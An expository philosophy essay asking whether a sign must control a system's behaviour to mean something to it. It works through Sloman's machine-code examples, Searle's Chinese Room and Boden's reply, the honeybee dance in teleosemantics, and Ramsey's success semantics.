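# Must a symbol control behaviour to have meaning for a system?

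## The question and the forms it takes

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether a sign must control behaviour to mean something to the system that contains it. A *sign* (or symbol) is any physical state or pattern that may carry meaning, such as ink on paper, a voltage in a chip or the firing of a group of nerve cells. Its *content*, or meaning, is the object, action or state of affairs it is about. For example, when a sergeant shouts "Halt!" and a soldier stops walking, the order's content shows in what the soldier does. By contrast, the same soldier keeps at home a grandparent's book in a language that nobody in the house can read, and its sentences make no difference to what the family does.

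One side in the dispute holds that a sign has meaning for a system only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour (the *use requirement*). The other side holds that something other than use, such as the sign's structure or the information it carries, fixes its content (the *no-use view*).

The words "for a system" distinguish what a symbol means to the system itself from what it means to people studying the system. People can tell a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree reads them, as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*. Defenders of the use requirement conclude that the rings have only *derived meaning*, the meaning a sign has because people interpret it. Martínez raises the same worry about brains. Many neuroscientists hold that activity in a visual area called V4 represents colour. If the scientists choose the conditions under which that activity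 counts as accurate, they have a theory of what it represents for them but not of what it represents for the brain.

### Meaning an action and meaning anything at all

The simplest version of the use requirement concerns actions. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, proposed that a symbol S denotes an action A to a symbol-user U when, roughly, "S makes U do A". This proposal is easily confused with a much wider claim, that a sign has meaning only if it guides action. The two claims need separate treatment because a counterexample to one may not refute the other.

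"Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is a counterexample to the claim that every sign about an action must bring that action about. The sentence describes an action, but understanding it doesn't lead anyone to perform that action. This doesn't refute the wider claim that a symbol must control some behaviour to have meaning for a system. A student who understands the sentence may write a date in an exam because of it, and a defender of the use requirement can hold that such effects give the sentence its meaning for the student.

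The sentence and the sergeant's order differ in their kind of content. *Directive content* concerns what to do, and *descriptive content* concerns how things are (many authors write "imperative" and "indicative" instead). Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, illustrates the difference with a grocery list, an example she takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose the list does not match the contents of the bag. If it was a shopping list, the shopper bought the wrong things. If it was an inventory of the purchases, the list is wrong. The marks on the paper could be identical in both cases. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* applies it to the mind, where beliefs, like assertions, are true or false, and desires, like commands, are satisfied or unsatisfied. The claim that a sign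 means an action only if it guides that action therefore holds at most for directive content.

Sloman saw this and defined factual signs separately. S means to U that P is the case if, in certain contexts, S causes U to do certain things only if P is the case. For example, a program might leave a loop only when the test "the counter equals zero" comes out true. The test causes the machine to leave the loop, but it is about the counter, not about leaving the loop.

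Millikan reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Her belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help her keep dry, in the way her cognitive system is built to work, only if the umbrella is there. That makes the umbrella's being there the belief's truth condition. On both accounts, what the user of a description does partly determines its content, even though the description is not about the user's behaviour.

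### Being a sign and having a particular content

Asking what makes something a sign at all also differs from asking what gives it one content and not another. Martínez calls these the representational status question and the content question. In this literature, "representation" is the usual word for an inner sign with content. Few researchers would say that the state of a single ion channel in a nerve cell represents anything, and a theory of status should explain why. Many researchers do count place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, as representations. A theory of content should then explain why they represent places and not, in Martínez's example, days of the week.

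Use might help to answer either question, or both. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) observes that such a map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. One could hold that the map is a sign for a traveller because she consults it, while the layout of its lines determines which streets it shows. Use would then answer only the status question. One could also hold that her use of the map makes it a map of streets rather than a record of ink.

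In *More about Error* and the chapter after it, Cummins (1996) argues that a system's use of a representation determines its target but not its content. The target is the thing the system is trying to represent on a given occasion, and to use a representation is to apply it to a target. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street out of the corner of your eye and take it for a cat. The target is the paper, the content is *cat*, and the error is the mismatch between them. Cummins argues that theories that derive content from use undermine the notion of error.

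The use requirement makes controlling behaviour necessary for meaning, but not sufficient. When a spinal motoneuron fires, the muscle it connects to becomes more likely to contract, yet Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, denies that the firing represents a command to contract. She calls such states triggers because they reliably produce a behaviour but represent nothing. Defenders of the use requirement still have to explain what a sign has that a trigger lacks.

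### Five positions on use

Much of the disagreement is about how strictly to interpret the word "use". In *In Defense of Representation*, Markman and Dietrich (2000) describe a minimal kind of representation that they hope all cognitive scientists can accept: an internal state carrying information that the system uses in pursuing its goals. A thermostat meets this condition, but a sunburn and an eardrum do not, even though they carry information about sun exposure and sound. The definition leaves open whether the system must be using the information now, or must ever use it. There are at least five answers, ranging roughly from strict to permissive.

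*Present use* is the strictest form of the requirement: a symbol has meaning for a system only while it is controlling the system's behaviour. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals curves more or less as the room warms or cools, and its curvature switches the heater on and off. If the heater loses power, the strip still bends with the temperature but no longer controls anything. On this view, the curvature then means nothing to the system until the power returns.

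*Dispositional use* requires only that the sign would steer the system if suitable circumstances or wants arose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who believes for most of their life that Hegel's thrice-great grandson was born in Louisville, Kentucky, although the belief hardly ever plays a role in their mental life. Philosophers call this a standing belief, in contrast to an occurrent one, which is in use at the moment. If meaning required present use, the belief would have no meaning on nearly every day the person held it, but under dispositional use it has meaning throughout, since the person would give the right answer if asked.

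*Functional use* requires that selection, design or training produced the sign to steer the system, whether or not it steers anything now. In Millikan's version, the proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what things of that type have been doing that explains why they continue to be reproduced. A thing may seldom perform its proper function. The function of the blink reflex is to keep things out of the eye, even though it may do so only once in many blinks. Similarly, a desire to square the circle can never bring about its own fulfilment, but Millikan still counts it as directive because it comes from a system whose function is to form desires and, when conditions allow, to be moved by them to fulfil them.

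Functional and dispositional use can be ranked only roughly by strictness. An item can have a function without the matching disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a diseased pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. An item can also have the disposition without the function, as when an inner state began steering an animal yesterday by pure accident and so has no history of selection. Functions can also lapse. On accounts that base function on recent selection, an emu's vestigial wings no longer have the function of flight. A functional requirement is therefore easier for broken systems to meet than a dispositional one, but harder for systems that work by accident.

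*Usability* requires only that the system has, or could acquire, processes able to use the sign. The sign need not control the system's behaviour, or have been produced to do so. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguish the information a state carries from its usefulness for the system's goals, the format in which the state carries it, and the system's actual use of it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A rat's brain might hold details of the texture of a maze's walls in a format that other brain areas could easily read, even though the details don't help the rat through the maze. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, which is useful for many tasks, but the brain must process the signal further before a simple readout can extract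 the object's identity.

Whether a format is usable depends on the user. Baker and colleagues compare the retina's signal to an encrypted file, which could be said to represent its original contents only for those who hold the key. Usability also depends on which skills count as ones the user "could acquire". The soldier's family could learn the language of the grandparent's book, so the book already means something to them if skills they could learn count, but not if only their current skills do.

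The *no-use view* drops even this. Cummins distinguishes what a scheme of signs can represent from what a given system can exploit, and illustrates the difference with Galileo's use of the areas of geometrical figures to represent distances. Vertical lengths represent time and horizontal lengths represent velocity. A body moving at a constant velocity *v* for a time *t* covers a distance *vt*, the area of a rectangle. A body accelerating uniformly from rest to *v* in the same time covers ½*vt*, the area of a right triangle. If the acceleration is not uniform, the long side of the triangle becomes a curve. Cummins holds that the area under the curve still represents the distance, even though the straightedge-and-compass geometry of the day could not compare that area with others.

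*Representation and unexploited content* calls the content in such cases *unexploited*, meaning that a sign has it although the system containing the sign cannot currently use it. The paper argues that theories which derive content from biological function cannot allow for such content. Someone who thinks content must be usable can accept the example of Galileo's curved figure, because mathematicians later acquired the missing methods. The no-use view goes further and holds that the figure's area would have represented the distance even if nobody had ever found a way to work with it.

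Another version of the no-use view relies on information instead of structure. Baker and colleagues sort the scientific literature into three levels. At the most permissive level, an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. This conception is common in machine learning, but the review notes that it does not allow for misrepresentation. For example, a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will at first reach to the wrong side for objects, even though their visual system carries as much information about the objects' locations as anyone else's.

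Not everyone thinks one of these positions must be correct. Baker and colleagues think the stricter and looser conceptions suit different research projects. Sloman held that different sets of conditions define different concepts of meaning, and that it is pointless to ask which concept is right.

### What counts as behaviour

The use requirement refers to what a system does, and that phrase can be read as broadly or as narrowly as "use". Millikan's belief about the umbrella can lead her to go to the closet or to write a note telling a visitor where to look. It can also help her work out, without moving, whether her friend Susan has brought the umbrella back.

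In the narrowest sense, only bodily movement is behaviour. The simplest theories that treat belief as a disposition, which many philosophers held in the first half of the twentieth century, counted only observable behaviour. A broader sense includes any output, such as text. The distinction matters little for people, who have to move to speak or write, but it matters a great deal for a language model, a program that produces text and has no body. *Representation in large language models* discusses a use condition for such programs, which requires that the model tend to use a belief-like state to determine "what probability distribution to output, or what text to produce". The probability distribution is the model's estimate of how likely each possible next piece of text is. The paper's own condition is more specific, requiring the state to play a mechanistic role that supports robust behaviour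 related to the feature it represents.

The broadest sense counts internal processing as well. Baker and colleagues note that a state may affect outward behaviour only after a delay, through further processing and storage, so the effect to look for may be an effect on memory. This sense makes the use requirement easiest to meet, because almost any state of a brain or a computer affects some other state of it. Anyone who adopts it therefore has to specify which internal effects amount to use.

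How strictly to take "use" and what to count as behaviour are independent choices. A woman lies still and adds up a column of figures in her head. Someone who requires present use must deny that the figures mean anything to her while she does so if they count only bodily movement as behaviour, but will say that they do if they also count internal processing. Both choices arise in each of the cases below, from a machine-code instruction to a language model, and people who seem to disagree about whether a sign needs a use sometimes differ only about what they count as behaviour.

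## A machine-code instruction and a filing cabinet

A machine-code instruction is a pattern of bits that a computer's processor carries out directly. It is one of the clearest cases of a sign controlling a system. Sloman, a philosopher then at the University of Sussex, started from such instructions in a paper for the 1985 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He contrasted the computer with a filing cabinet, which contains information but understands nothing. A letter in the cabinet may be about a customer's debt, but its contents don't affect how the drawer opens and shuts.

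Being more active than a filing cabinet is not enough for understanding. Photocopiers and card-sorters are active, but Sloman denies that they understand anything. Giving the right answers isn't enough either. A programmer with extraordinary foresight could store a reply to every question a group of testers would ask. The machine would pass the test by looking up the replies, but would fail at the first question the programmer hadn't foreseen. Sloman concludes that one has to examine how a machine produces its behaviour before crediting it with understanding.

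Many programs of the time worked by translating English sentences into an internal code. Sloman argues that if the machine doesn't understand the code, it is little closer to understanding than the filing cabinet, and a second translation would only repeat the problem. Some signs must therefore mean something to the machine without translation. He looks for them among signs that refer to things inside the machine, where simple cause and effect can link a sign to what it refers to.

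### What an instruction means to the machine

On Sloman's general definition, a symbol S refers to an object O for a user U if S makes U's activities relate to or involve O. The object may be a location in the machine's memory, a property or a type of action. For actions, the definition becomes the one already quoted, "S makes U do A". A "user" need not have goals, since a plant uses water in photosynthesis without having any. Sloman defines reference to numbers separately. A symbol refers to a number if the machine handles it, and others of its class, in the ways characteristic of counting and adding. Sloman thinks this comes very close to a young child's grasp of number words, which are just a memorised sequence used in counting.

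"S makes U do A" alone would also cover the card-sorter, which drops a card into a particular bin because of the holes in it. Sloman bases his case for the computer on a longer list of conditions. Computers also combine simple symbols into complex ones by rules, make some actions depend on tests, and compare and change the symbols themselves.

In their 1975 lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976, Newell and Simon had already defined a similar relation, *designation*. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can either affect the object or "behave in ways dependent on the object". The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Sloman's symbol *makes* the machine do something, whereas Newell and Simon require only that the system *can* do something once it has the expression.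 They also require an expression to persist until something changes or deletes it.

An invented computer shows where the difference between "makes" and "can" matters. Each of its instructions has eight bits, three for the operation and five for a memory location. The computer keeps a running total, which starts at zero. Location 21 holds the number 4, location 22 holds the number 3, and locations 1 to 7 hold this program:

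| Location | Instruction | What the processor does on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD 21 | adds the number in location 21 to the running total |
| 2 | DECREASE 22 | subtracts 1 from the number in location 22 |
| 3 | JUMP-IF-ZERO 5 | goes to location 5 if the subtraction left zero, and otherwise to location 4 |
| 4 | JUMP 1 | goes back to location 1 |
| 5 | HALT | stops |
| 6 | CLEAR 20 | sets the number in location 20 to zero |
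| 7 | RETURN | goes back to the line that called the subroutine |

The processor runs the loop three times, adding 4 each time, and stops with a total of 12. On Sloman's definitions, ADD denotes an action to the machine because it makes the machine add, and "21" refers to a memory location because it directs the adding to that location. The condition in the jump instruction in location 3 is a factual sign. The jump makes the processor leave the loop only if the number in location 22 is zero, so the condition means to the machine that this number is zero.

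Locations 6 and 7 hold a subroutine, a piece of program that other lines can call. The programmer wrote it to wipe an old result from location 20. Running it requires an eighth operation, CALL, which no line of the program contains, so the processor always stops without carrying out CLEAR 20.

### The instruction that never runs

If a symbol has meaning only while it is being used, then CLEAR 20 means nothing to the machine, and ADD 21 means something only at three brief moments and nothing while the processor is executing the other lines of the loop. This is awkward because the instruction doesn't change between one addition and the next. Sloman's "S makes U do A" has the same consequence if taken literally. But he also writes that instructions have their meanings because they "systematically" cause actions, which suggests a regularity that holds even when the instruction is idle.

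On the dispositional view, CLEAR 20 has its meaning as long as the processor would clear location 20 on reaching it. But it is hard to say which circumstances count. A programmer could add a CALL, and the processor would then carry out the subroutine. However, no run of the current program will reach location 6, whatever numbers locations 21 and 22 hold. CLEAR 20 therefore has a meaning for the processor, but arguably none for the processor and this program together. Newell and Simon's word "can" doesn't settle which circumstances count either.

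The functional view avoids this difficulty. The programmer wrote CLEAR 20 to make the machine clear location 20, so the instruction has that content even if no line calls it or the circuit that does the clearing burns out. Suppose an electrical disturbance leaves the same eight bits in location 9. They have content on the dispositional view, because the processor would clear location 20 if it reached them, but not on the functional view, because nobody put them there for a purpose.

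Usability gives content to both sets of bits, since the processor has circuits that can carry them out. It might also give content to instructions written for a different make of computer, because the machine could acquire an emulator, a program that lets one computer run another's instructions.

On the no-use view, something other than use must connect these eight bits with clearing a location. Structure doesn't seem to connect them, because the three bits for CLEAR have nothing in common with clearing, and another manufacturer could have chosen three different ones. Information doesn't either, because the bits carry information about what caused them, such as the programmer's typing, and not about an event that never takes place. The list of codes in the machine's manual could connect them, but then the content would come from the people who wrote the manual. Machine code is thus an unfavourable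 case for the no-use view. Cummins's example of Galileo's figures suits the view better, because areas and distances vary in the same way whether or not anyone uses this fact.

### The same bits read as data

In the invented computer, the bits for CLEAR are 010 and the bits for location 20 are 10100, so location 6 holds the pattern 01010100. As an ordinary binary number this is 84, and in ASCII, a standard code for text, it is a capital T. If the programmer changed the first line to ADD 6, the processor would add 84 on each pass and stop with a total of 252. If the computer had a screen, it could display the same bits as a letter.

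Sloman's definitions easily account for this. In the addition, the pattern refers to the number 84 because the machine treats it in the way characteristic of adding. When the processor executes it as an instruction, the same pattern denotes an action. Sloman also argues that the role of a sentence-like symbol depends on how a program uses it, not on its form. The program can store the symbol as an assertion, look it up as a question, or take it as a goal. Only the symbol's role changes in that example, whereas the content of 01010100 changes too.

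A program can also copy the bits in location 6 to another location without adding or executing them. Sloman would describe this as treating a symbol as an object. The address "6" refers to the pattern of bits, but the pattern need not refer to anything. It still has an effect, because it determines which bits appear in the new location. A defender of the use requirement therefore can't count every effect of a sign as a use that gives it content.

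The example also creates a problem for the dispositional view. The idle bits in location 6 would make the processor clear location 20 if it executed them, but would add 84 to the total if it added them. The dispositional view has to give the bits both contents or explain why only one counts. The functional view can choose between them because the programmer put the bits there for the processor to execute.

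Anderson and Perlis (2002), in *Symbol Systems*, report that Newell later made it explicit that symbols depend on use, by defining a symbol as whatever can designate something through a given machine. On this definition, a thing is a symbol only in relation to a system that uses it, and almost anything can become one. Anderson and Perlis think even the 1976 definition was so broad that it would be hard to name a physical thing it excludes.

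### Why storage cannot separate true from false

Sloman notes that simple computer languages contain requests and instructions but no assertions, meaning factual statements that the machine adds to a store of beliefs. Programmers can easily provide such a store, but Sloman argues that storing statements would not by itself give the machine a distinction between true and false. If the filing cabinet has two drawers of statements, one labelled 1 and the other 0, someone without a key to the labels can't tell which drawer holds the statements the firm accepts, because a clerk can file a false statement as easily as a true one.

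The computer's operations on 1 and 0 don't determine which of them means "true", because of a symmetry that logicians call duality. Consider a circuit that outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The circuit computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 1 stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same circuit computes "or". The whole machine can be consistently reinterpreted in this way. This includes programs that prove theorems, since a proof that preserves truth from its premises to its conclusion can equally be read as preserving falsity.

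A defender of the no-use view could reply that the two drawers concern only whether the firm accepts a statement, and that "the bridge is safe" means the same in either drawer. But because of duality, the workings of the circuit also don't determine whether a stored formula means "the bridge is safe *and* the road is open" or "the bridge is safe *or* the road is open", which differ in content.

Sloman describes several ways to break the symmetry. A program can check its stored statements instead of assuming that they are correct, and truth is then associated with being able to survive thorough checking. He calls this an elementary form of self-consciousness, and grants that the checks may also go wrong. Alternatively, the program can treat any statement in the store as true unless it is labelled false. On its own, this convention looks as reversible as the labels on the drawers, since a store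 could just as well hold only the statements that the program rejects.

Sloman finds a deeper asymmetry in motives. He proposes that truth is the value of those beliefs that generally enable a system to satisfy its desires by rational planning. A traveller who wants to cross a river and plans using true statements about the bridge will usually get across. Sloman says "generally" because a true belief can lead to a disastrous plan when the planner combines it with a false one, and because satisfying one desire may defeat a more important one.

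Checking and planning both use stored statements, so the argument supports the use requirement for signs that can be true or false. It also shows that the conditional jump in the example program achieves little. We can say that the processor jumps if it is true that the number is zero, or that it jumps if it is false that the number isn't zero, and the machine has no motives that would favour either description.

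Sloman also thinks motives matter because people care about what they understand. A machine without desires of its own could understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but he wouldn't trust it to run a large company or look after children. He adds that a machine might develop desires through years of experience, which would make it harder to claim that they were only its programmer's.

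### Reference to things the machine cannot reach

Sloman does not apply his simple causal definitions to everything a symbol can be about. People use symbols to refer to Julius Caesar, but no symbol can make a machine act on him, because he is dead. They also refer to distant events and hypothetical objects. Sloman concludes that a symbol can refer to something without any direct causal connection to it.

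Part of a symbol's meaning can come instead from its connections with other symbols. The axioms of Euclidean geometry, together with rules of inference, partly define "point" and "line" by limiting what the words could stand for. Sloman suggests that a person blind from birth can similarly attach meanings to colour words that are not too different from a sighted person's, because much of the meaning lies in links with concepts both people have, such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe".

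Meanings of this kind remain incomplete, because different possible worlds can fit the same axioms. Sloman therefore keeps a weak causal condition. A thinker with no causal connection to its environment could think about a world of a certain kind, but not about this world or the Tower of London. The connection may be indirect, such as through what others say.

Sloman illustrates this with two programs. P1 has television cameras, mechanical arms and a terminal for exchanging messages. P2 has only the terminal, and contains all of P1 except parts of the code for interacting with the cameras and arms. He holds that P2 can think about the same world as P1, like a blind and paralysed person who can talk and listen.

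If Sloman is right, P2 refutes the narrow claim that a symbol must be able to guide bodily movement to have meaning. It doesn't refute broader forms of the use requirement, because P2's symbols still guide its inferences and messages. One might say the same of today's text-only language models. Sloman also requires that such a program's internal symbols and procedures be rich enough to support sensing and acting. This resembles usability, since P2's symbols could help steer an arm if someone restored the missing code.

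### Searle's objection: all of it is derived

Sloman was writing partly in answer to the philosopher John Searle, who denies in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that a computer can understand anything merely by running a program. Searle's main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't say so.

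Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside send in batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and sending other symbols back. Unknown to him, the batches are a story, some background information and questions, and the symbols he returns are answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either.

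The Chinese Room argument is about what is sufficient for understanding. The rules and the incoming symbols determine what Searle writes, and nobody understands the result. Defenders of the use requirement can accept this, because they claim only that control is necessary for meaning. A gun's firing pin is a simpler example of control without meaning. But the argument threatens Sloman's further claim that even simple computers attach primitive meanings to their own symbols.

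Searle thinks any meaning in a computer is derived, because the aboutness its states seem to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program and use it. He thinks people say that an adding machine knows how to add because they treat their tools as extensions of their own purposes, and that the machine itself understands nothing. If he is right, neither ADD 21 nor CLEAR 20 means anything to the machine, whether or not a line calls CLEAR 20.

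Sloman agrees that behaviour alone doesn't establish understanding and that a mind needs machinery with the right causal powers. A person working through millions of steps would get tired or bored and make mistakes, so Searle in his room is a poor example of such machinery. In Sloman's view, Searle refutes only the extreme claim that *any* way of running a suitable program would produce understanding.

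Sloman appeals to causes inside the machine to answer the charge that the instruction's meaning is derived from people. If someone renamed DECREASE 22 to INCREASE 22 in the manual, the number in location 22 would still go down. Searle could reply that only the change in voltage is independent of people, and that describing it as subtraction is already an interpretation. He did later argue that one can assign a computational interpretation to anything, even the molecules in the paint on a wall.

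The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a reply from several of Searle's critics. A program describes what a computer would have done if its states or inputs had been different, and no program describes a wall in this way. Anyone who accepts this reply identifies the program a machine runs partly by events that never occur. They then have little reason to insist that the meaning of the program's instructions depends on their present use.

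Other critics of Searle grant that he wouldn't understand Chinese but argue that something else might. According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rules and paper understands it. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher suggested in 1980 that the running program might instead create a distinct mind. The philosopher David Cole later supported this idea by pointing out that, if someone asked in Chinese "How tall are you?", the reply would not be Searle's own answer. This makes it less clear that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese is what matters, but it doesn't show that anyone in the room understands the language.

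### Boden's reply and the English rulebook

Boden (1988), in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*, rejects Searle's claims that computational theories are too formal to explain mental processes and that computer hardware obviously lacks the causal powers of a brain. Searle had compared the biological basis of understanding with photosynthesis. Boden objects that scientists know how chlorophyll helps to produce carbohydrates, whereas nobody knows how the brain's chemistry makes a thought be about something. Researchers who study the question look mainly at the information that nerve cells carry, and other materials might carry it too.

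She also disputes Searle's conclusion about robots. He imagined himself inside a robot, handling symbols without knowing that some came from its camera and others moved its limbs, and claimed that neither he nor the robot would understand anything. Boden replies that Searle is playing the part of the robot's brain, and that people, not their brains, understand English. His failure to understand would therefore not show that the robot failed to.

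Boden's best-known argument, the English Reply, is that Searle has to understand English to follow the rulebook, so the room contains some understanding even though he doesn't understand Chinese. According to *Boden's Reply*, a lecture outline from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, the lesson for computers is that programs aren't purely formal. A program makes certain events happen depending on the information it has, so a correct description of it must include at least some content. *Weak Strong AI* develops this into the modest claim that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding.

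Searle learned English before he entered the room, but nothing inside a computer reads its instructions as he reads the rules, since the processor consists of transistors that change state. His understanding of the rulebook is therefore no evidence that a processor understands machine code, and the argument has to rest on the claim that programs make things happen. The philosopher John Haugeland, however, held that we can make sense of a computer executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions as meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's other critics need not agree with Haugeland.

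The English Reply nevertheless separates two kinds of content that the Chinese Room treats as one. The English rules concern shapes on paper and what to write next, which the man in the room can see and do. The Chinese characters concern restaurants and hamburgers, but he never connects the characters with those things. Someone could agree with Searle that the program doesn't understand "hamburger" and still agree with Sloman that ADD 21 means something to the processor, because the number it adds is in the machine's own memory. The Chinese Room gives a strong reason to doubt that the program understands "hamburger", but a much weaker reason to doubt that an instruction means something to the processor.

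Whether the instruction's meaning is the machine's own depends on what makes meaning underived. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because he thought genuine content has to come from natural selection or learning. On his account, CLEAR 20 has only the function its programmer gave it, whereas a state a machine acquired by learning might have content of its own. Daniel Dennett held that all meaning is derived, including the meaning of human thoughts.

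Something can have underived content, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it, and still mean nothing to the system that contains it. Some of Searle's critics point out that a photograph of Alan Turing is of Turing even if a viewer takes it for a picture of someone else. The photograph is still of Turing when it is stored in a filing cabinet, but it means nothing to the cabinet.

Sloman thought it pointless to look for the one right concept of meaning, and treated his conditions as typical features that people, animals and machines have to different degrees. Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees but insisted that some cases are clear, and that a computer's understanding is "zero".

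Sloman thought people would still want to ask whether a machine *really* thinks or feels pain, even after researchers knew in detail how it resembles a person and how it differs. He compared this to someone before Einstein pointing at a spot in empty space and asking whether their finger would be in that very place five minutes later. In both cases, he argued, the questioner assumes a lasting entity where there is only a network of relations. He concluded that the remaining question about machines is an ethical one that requires a decision about how to treat them.

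## The honeybee's dance

Searle thought that a computer's instructions get their meaning from the people who write and use them. People didn't design the honeybee's dance, and it guided bees to flowers long before anyone studied it. If the dance has meaning, that meaning doesn't come from people, so the dance is a better test than a computer of whether use can give a sign meaning.

A forager that has found nectar returns to the dark hive and dances on the vertical comb. She runs in a straight line while waggling her body, circles back to where she started and repeats the run. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the direction of the nectar and the direction of the sun, so a run 40 degrees to the right of straight up sends other bees 40 degrees to the right of the sun. The farther away the nectar is, the longer she waggles, very roughly a second for each kilometre.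 The bees that crowd around her then fly out and search near the nectar.

### How the followers' response fixes the content

Millikan derives the dance's content from the behaviour of the bees that respond to it. The dancer is the *producer* of the sign, and the bees that follow the dance are its *consumers*. A producer and a consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles.

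Teleosemantic theories derive content from biological function, and *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) sets out the reasoning in general terms. A consumer responds to a sign R with behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve some end E. The content of R is the condition C that ensures that B achieves E. Suppose R is a two-second run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The followers respond by flying about two kilometres in the matching direction and searching there (B), and the purpose of this response is to bring back nectar (E). They can bring back nectar from that place only if there is nectar there (C), so the dance means that there is nectar at that place.

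For Millikan, past successes determine what the dance means. Mendelovici (2016) explains in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* that, on this theory, the content is a "normal condition", one that had to hold for consumers to do their job in the way that natural selection favoured. If other insects have emptied the flowers since the forager left, the condition doesn't hold and the dance is false, even if a follower happens to find a different patch of flowers on the way. Papineau gives the similar example of a thirsty monkey that sets out for a dried-up stream and comes across a pool. The monkey gets water only by luck, so its belief about the stream hasn't done its job.

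A signal's content doesn't depend on what prompts its producer. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear the alarm call for eagles. Papineau supposes that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls, though he doesn't claim that this is true of real vervets. Looking up benefits the listeners only when there is an eagle, so the call still means that there is an eagle. The signal can be useful even if it is usually false, because looking up needlessly does little harm and missing an eagle may be fatal.

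*Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* (Shea 2013) uses an invented code to show how much a signal's meaning depends on its consumers, here the bees that follow the dance. Suppose bees signalled distance by the number of waggles, and followers flew 100 metres after seeing three. Three waggles would then mean nectar 100 metres away. If the followers had evolved to fly 60 metres after three waggles, and had found nectar there often enough to benefit, three waggles would have meant nectar 60 metres away.

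The theory also gives content to dances that no bee has ever performed. Perhaps no forager has ever happened to dance at exactly 84 degrees to the vertical. Shea explains that such a dance would still have content, because selection favoured a mechanism that works by a general rule relating the angle of the dance to the direction of flight. The rule covers the new angle, although each follower responds only to the dance in front of her and makes no use of the relations between dances.

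### Descriptive and directive at once

Millikan holds that the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs bees to go there. She calls signs of this kind *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. The directive content is the response, and the descriptive content is the condition under which the response succeeds. A hen's food call works the same way. It brings her chicks to her, which feeds them only if there is food where she is. The call therefore means both "come here and eat" and "there is food here".

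Millikan denies that such a sign is just a description and an order joined together. A bee that had only a description would need to combine it with a desire for nectar and infer where to fly. The dance requires no such inference, because moving the nectar changes the dance, which in turn changes the flight. She thinks signs like this are more primitive than beliefs and desires, because an animal needs more advanced abilities to store a fact it has no immediate use for, or to represent a goal it doesn't yet know how to reach. Even then, she argues, a stored fact ultimately benefits the animal only if it can be combined with some goal.

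Real bees may be more complex than this. Millikan cites evidence that a dance leads the follower to mark the nectar's location on an inner map. But she argues that if bees use the mark only to fly to that location, both the mark and the dance that produces it are pushmi-pullyu representations. She finds the same double content in human speech. A parent who tells a child "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is both describing what people do and telling the child what to do.

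Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that theories like Millikan's can't confine this double content to simple signs. Millikan's claim about simple signs, combined with the theories' basic principles, implies that every representation is pushmi-pullyu. After all, any sign with a consumer has both a response and a condition under which that response succeeds. The theory could then no longer distinguish a shopping list from an inventory. A defender could reply that a belief has no single response. Millikan's belief about her umbrella may lead her to go to the closet or write a note, depending on what she wants, so neither action is a good candidate for the belief's directive content.

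### The chicken and the caterpillar

The idea that content is a condition for success is older than teleosemantics. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed it in his 1927 paper *Facts and Propositions*, using the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant past experiences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) explains, he took the chicken to believe that these caterpillars are poisonous. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but if they are harmless the chicken just misses a meal. Ramsey's general formula was that any set of actions that is useful if and only if *p* might be called a belief that *p*.

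The formula doesn't mention natural selection. Frank Ramsey took an animal's belief to be a disposition to act, so his view is a form of dispositional use. He made the content of beliefs that people express in words depend partly on the words, but he connected these beliefs with action too. In 1929 he described a belief as a map "by which we steer".

Later philosophers extended the formula to human beliefs in a theory called *success semantics*. One difficulty is that people rarely act on one belief alone, so a failed action doesn't show which belief was false. Papineau's version, which he combines with natural selection, includes desires. If a desire for food and a belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because otherwise going there wouldn't satisfy the desire. Others have revised the theory to meet objections, but González de Prado Salas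 argues in *Still Unsuccessful* (2018) that its main problems remain unsolved.

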